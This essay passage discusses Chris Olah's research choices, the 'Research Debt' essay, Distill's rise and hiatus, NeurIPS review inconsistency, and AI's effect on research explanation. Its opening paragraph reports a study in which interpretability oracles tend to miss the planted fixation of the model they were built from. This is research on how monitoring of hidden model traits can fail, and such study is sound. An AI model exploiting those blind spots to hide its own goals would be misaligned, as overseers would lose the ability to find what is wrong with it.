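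Newer tools also have problems. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. They built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines, according to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but detect the other model's. This is a problem for safety because an oracle built from an untrustworthy model may be worst at finding what is wrong with that model. Even Olah's team at Anthropic no longer focuses mainly on full understanding, according to Lindsey's 2026 update on its priorities.

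So Olah chose his problem very well, even though his strongest claim about it now looks doubtful. A newcomer in December 2026 who wants to bet on an undervalued problem, as he did, will have to find one that most researchers are still ignoring. Interpretability is now popular, so most newcomers to it would be speeding up work that others are already doing. Nanda still thinks the field needs more people, because AI safety as a whole gets too little investment and some researchers suit this work much better than anything else.

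## Writing explanations, and what the journal Distill showed

Olah's diagrams of machine learning stood out partly because few researchers explained the field well. He thinks most fields have this problem and that it holds research back.

### Research debt

Olah and Shan Carter named the problem in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay that Olah mostly wrote and Carter illustrated. The name comes from technical debt, which programmers build up when they write messy code to finish quickly, slowing all later work on it. Olah and Carter compare learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers climbs to the top and adds a few stones, so the next has further to climb. People tend to be proud of the climb, but Olah and Carter think really good tutorials and textbooks could make it far easier, as staircases would.

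The essay describes four forms of research debt. Poor exposition means nobody has explained an important idea well. Undigested ideas are still as rough as when someone first had them. Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field gets stuck with whatever its founders happened to choose. Noise is the large volume of papers that no one has time to filter or summarise.

Distillation is the work of clearing this debt. Olah and Carter say it often means changing the idea itself, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So they doubt that a field can leave the job to one textbook author or to non-experts.

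In the interview, Olah described an extreme case from an article by the mathematician William Thurston, in which someone makes a lot of progress in a field very quickly and explains almost none of it. Newcomers can't build on results they don't understand, and they get no credit for proving them again, so the field dies.

### When a better explanation pays for itself

The essay also has a short mathematical argument about the cost of bad explanations. Suppose *n* researchers all want to follow each other's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's. Explaining takes *na* hours in total. Each person has *n* − 1 colleagues, so understanding takes *n*(*n* − 1)*b* hours, and the total is

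*na* + *n*(*n* − 1)*b*.

If the field doubles in size, the time spent explaining doubles, but the time spent understanding roughly quadruples.

Suppose each person in a group spends 40 hours explaining their work, and each colleague then needs 5 hours to understand it. If everyone spent 80 hours explaining instead, each colleague might need only 2.5. In a group of five, the better explanations would raise the group's total time from 300 hours to 450. With 17 people, the total would be 2,040 hours either way. With 50 people, the better explanations would cut the total from 14,250 hours to 10,125.

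Olah thinks this limits how large a field can get before it splits into specialties. If everyone has 200 hours for explaining and understanding, the 40-hour explanations leave 160 hours for reading, enough for 32 colleagues. The largest field in which everyone can follow everyone else's work therefore has 33 people, or 49 with the 80-hour explanations.

These numbers are invented, and in practice doubling the effort may not halve the reading time, but they show why good explanations are scarce. In the field of 33 people, someone who spends an extra 40 hours on an explanation saves their colleagues 80 hours but none of their own time.

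Polishing an explanation to save each reader a second makes sense only if many people will read it. Olah's most popular piece is a tutorial on LSTMs, a type of neural network for text and other sequences. He told 80,000 Hours that people had read it several million times. Saving a million readers one second each saves about 278 hours, or almost seven 40-hour weeks. With a hundred readers, the total saved is less than two minutes.

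Olah adds that the number of readers can jump once an explanation is better than all the others, because everyone starts recommending it. This is a reason to write one excellent explanation instead of several decent ones.

### How to write an explanation

Olah's advice comes down to three steps:

1. Rework your own understanding first. Olah finds it hard to say how to do this. He gets annoyed with the way he understands a topic and keeps at it until it "feels nice".
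2. Reduce how much the reader has to remember. Use diagrams, label the parts of equations and put reminders in the margin. Leave out any term you can do without, and avoid relying on something you explained many pages earlier.
3. Give the reader a reason to care about the idea and to push through the hard parts.

Making a diagram can also help with the first step. Gabriel Goh wrote an article for Distill about momentum, a method for speeding up neural network training. While turning his mental picture into an interactive diagram, he found gaps in his thinking, according to *Distill Update 2018*.

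Olah was puzzled that experts often work hard on an explanation that no one can follow, and then make it worse when they revise it. His theory is that experts already know all the terms and care about the subject, so they don't notice what they are asking of the reader. When readers complain, the experts add detail to be thorough. This gives readers more to remember, but the new version seems clear to the experts.

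If he is right, you won't find the problem by rereading your own draft. Giving it to someone who doesn't know the subject and asking where they got lost would work better. Olah also warns against dumbing an idea down, since the reader still needs the important part.

He said that readers have "seven or so" slots of working memory, though he added that he isn't a psychologist. Seven is George Miller's estimate from the 1950s. Nelson Cowan's later estimate is about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items remembered as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four chunks for someone who recognises each group. The limit also depends on the material. People can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

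*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when they couldn't silently repeat the items. Psychologists still disagree about the exact number. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared a task that researchers cite as evidence for a limit of four with one they cite for a limit of seven. The estimates differed by only about one when people saw the items briefly in the first task. Morra and colleagues think both tasks measure the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it to carry out the first task.

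So Olah's number is probably too high, which makes his advice more important. Chunks also help explain why experts misjudge their readers. A formula that an expert remembers as one chunk may be six separate symbols to a beginner.

### The theory behind Distill

Olah and his co-founders started Distill in 2017 because they thought a lack of academic credit was making good explanations scarce. Many people wanted to write them, but universities didn't count a tutorial or an interactive diagram as real research, so such work did little for the author's career. A peer-reviewed journal could publish it in a form that hiring committees would recognise. If lack of credit was the main obstacle, more people would then write explanations.

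Distill gained readers quickly, and by August 2018 it reported over a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. But it had published only 12 papers. The editors said they were content with this small number as long as the quality was outstanding.

On 2 July 2021, the editors announced in *Distill Hiatus* that the journal would stop taking new papers for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. They no longer believed their theory, partly because flexible institutions already took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while traditional ones ignored it even when Distill published it. They also thought the bigger obstacle was that these articles take an enormous amount of work and require both scientific and design skills.

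Olah made the same points to Wiblin. He said that even if a tutorial counts as much as a typical paper, it takes five times more effort to write, and that people who write tutorials anyway do it because they feel they have to.

The editors were well placed to judge this, but the notice has no data on whether a Distill article helped anyone get hired or promoted. The journal's experience also doesn't prove that rewards don't matter. By Olah's own figure, writing a tutorial would still bring only a fifth as much credit per hour as writing an ordinary paper. *Research Debt* said in 2017 that people who do this work also need places to learn it and reliable jobs, and a journal provided neither. Distill is therefore good evidence that ordinary academic credit isn't enough, but little evidence of what a salary would do.

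### Why the editors burned out

Most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors taught them. The editors were volunteers with full-time jobs, and they often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They also tended to get involved too late, when an article's basic structure was already fixed.

An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article. In 2018, Distill described this as paralysing and changed its review process. By 2021 the editors were giving less help, and reviews had become slow, much like those at an ordinary journal.

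Some critics thought it was corrupt for editors to publish in their own journal. The editors replied that few people in the world made this kind of article, so many of the authors were bound to be editors or their friends. In 2018 they had expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as the team grew. Instead, they turned away several editors' articles that they thought readers would have valued. When an editor helped enough to count as a co-author, accepting the credit also made it harder to claim that the journal's decision was independent.

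Distill blames the burnout of several volunteers partly on these conflicting goals and partly on standards nobody could sustain. Anyone starting a similar project could avoid much of this by having different people teach authors and judge their work, and agreeing in advance how many hours of help each author will get.

Olah still thinks the journal was valuable as an example of what is possible. He was also pleased with an experiment in which researchers wrote short papers discussing a controversial article instead of reviewing it anonymously. Some spent months on it.

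80,000 Hours released the interview almost six weeks after Distill announced its hiatus. But in the interview, Wiblin asks whether the team is going to shut Distill down, and Olah weighs its benefits and drawbacks without mentioning a hiatus. They probably recorded this part before July. Listeners in August would have got the impression that the journal's future was still undecided.

### Peer review and self-publication

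Olah and Wiblin also doubted that peer review is very reliable. Olah cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. He said that if one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 50% chance of accepting it too.

He was right. Cortes and Lawrence ran the experiment in 2014 and give the full results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. One accepted 43 and the other 44, but they both accepted only 22 of the same papers. Olah was also right that this is less bad than it sounds. Each committee accepted about half of the other's choices, while a committee that accepted 23.5% of papers at random would accept only about 23.5% of them.

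A larger experiment in 2021 had almost the same result. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 to highlight and the other picked 25, with three in common.

Reviewers seem to be better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant relationship between the scores of accepted papers and their citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did get more citations.

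The Distill editors concluded that most authors should publish their work themselves. Self-publishing is faster and allows interactive diagrams, and authors can ask colleagues for comments, which are often more useful than a formal review. The noisy results at NeurIPS partly support this view, since one committee's rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. But an unknown author has fewer colleagues to ask, and readers have less reason to trust a paper on a stranger's website.

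Distill doesn't seem to have resumed. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists nothing from it after 2021. Distill's article template is still free to use, and the hiatus notice suggested submitting to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI.

Distill's clearest successor is the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research. The team says there that it would previously have submitted to Distill. The site was still active in June 2026, when the team published several early results in *Circuits Updates* (2026), including some too minor to ever become a paper. The team asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

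This solves several of Distill's problems, because the authors have salaries and nobody expects a company's website to be neutral. But the site mainly presents Anthropic's own new research. It has kept Distill's style without giving outsiders more reason to explain other people's work.

### Has AI made research easier to follow?

Olah considers effort the main obstacle to explaining things, and AI has reduced it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes that human and AI tools now make it feasible to create spectacular animations of every mathematical concept. He compares these tools to tractors, and his own methods, such as chalk and the occasional PowerPoint graphic, to an ox-drawn plough.

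Authors can also get some of the help that Distill's editors used to give from automated tools. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors automated comments on their drafts before the 2026 deadline. According to STOC's *Experimental Program*, the tool was based on Google's Gemini model and optimised for mathematical rigour. It was therefore probably better at finding errors than at improving a diagram.

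But AI also produces results that need explaining. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied the proof with several other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. She then gave talks on it. One planned for November was to last two hours, with the first hour on background ideas.

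Most AI-made results won't get this much attention from experts. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The authors may then be unable to answer questions about their work. This is a new kind of research debt, because there may be nobody who understands the result well enough to explain it.

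The noise is getting worse too. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 it has 1,665 on its public list, even though no author may submit more than five. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference, so a newcomer with one good paper can still submit it.

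The argument about time shows how AI can make papers easier to understand and still leave researchers worse off. If AI halves the time needed to understand a paper but everyone publishes twice as many, each person spends 80 hours explaining two papers and still needs 5 hours to follow each colleague. With 200 hours each, the largest field in which everyone can follow everyone else's work shrinks from 33 people to 25. If AI also halves the time needed to explain a paper, the limit returns to 33, which is no higher than before, although the field publishes twice as many papers.

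STOC's main response is to require a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every 2027 submission, in which at least one author appears and presents the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI.

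The videos should make it harder to submit a paper that no author understands, although someone could still rehearse a script. They won't do much to reduce research debt, because STOC will not make them public. Only reviewers can see the explanations that about 1,665 authors or teams have had to prepare.

STOC began asking authors for videos in 2020 because of the pandemic, and people could watch those. In 2026 the organisers decided to record the talks at the conference instead, but four months later they seemed to have posted only the first day's. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, usually spends half a week on her video. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes putting her own on YouTube, where people watched it for 41 hours in total, equivalent to 114 people watching all of it. If half a week is 20 hours, the video saved as much time as it took to make if watching it was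 about 11 minutes quicker than reading for each of those 114 people.
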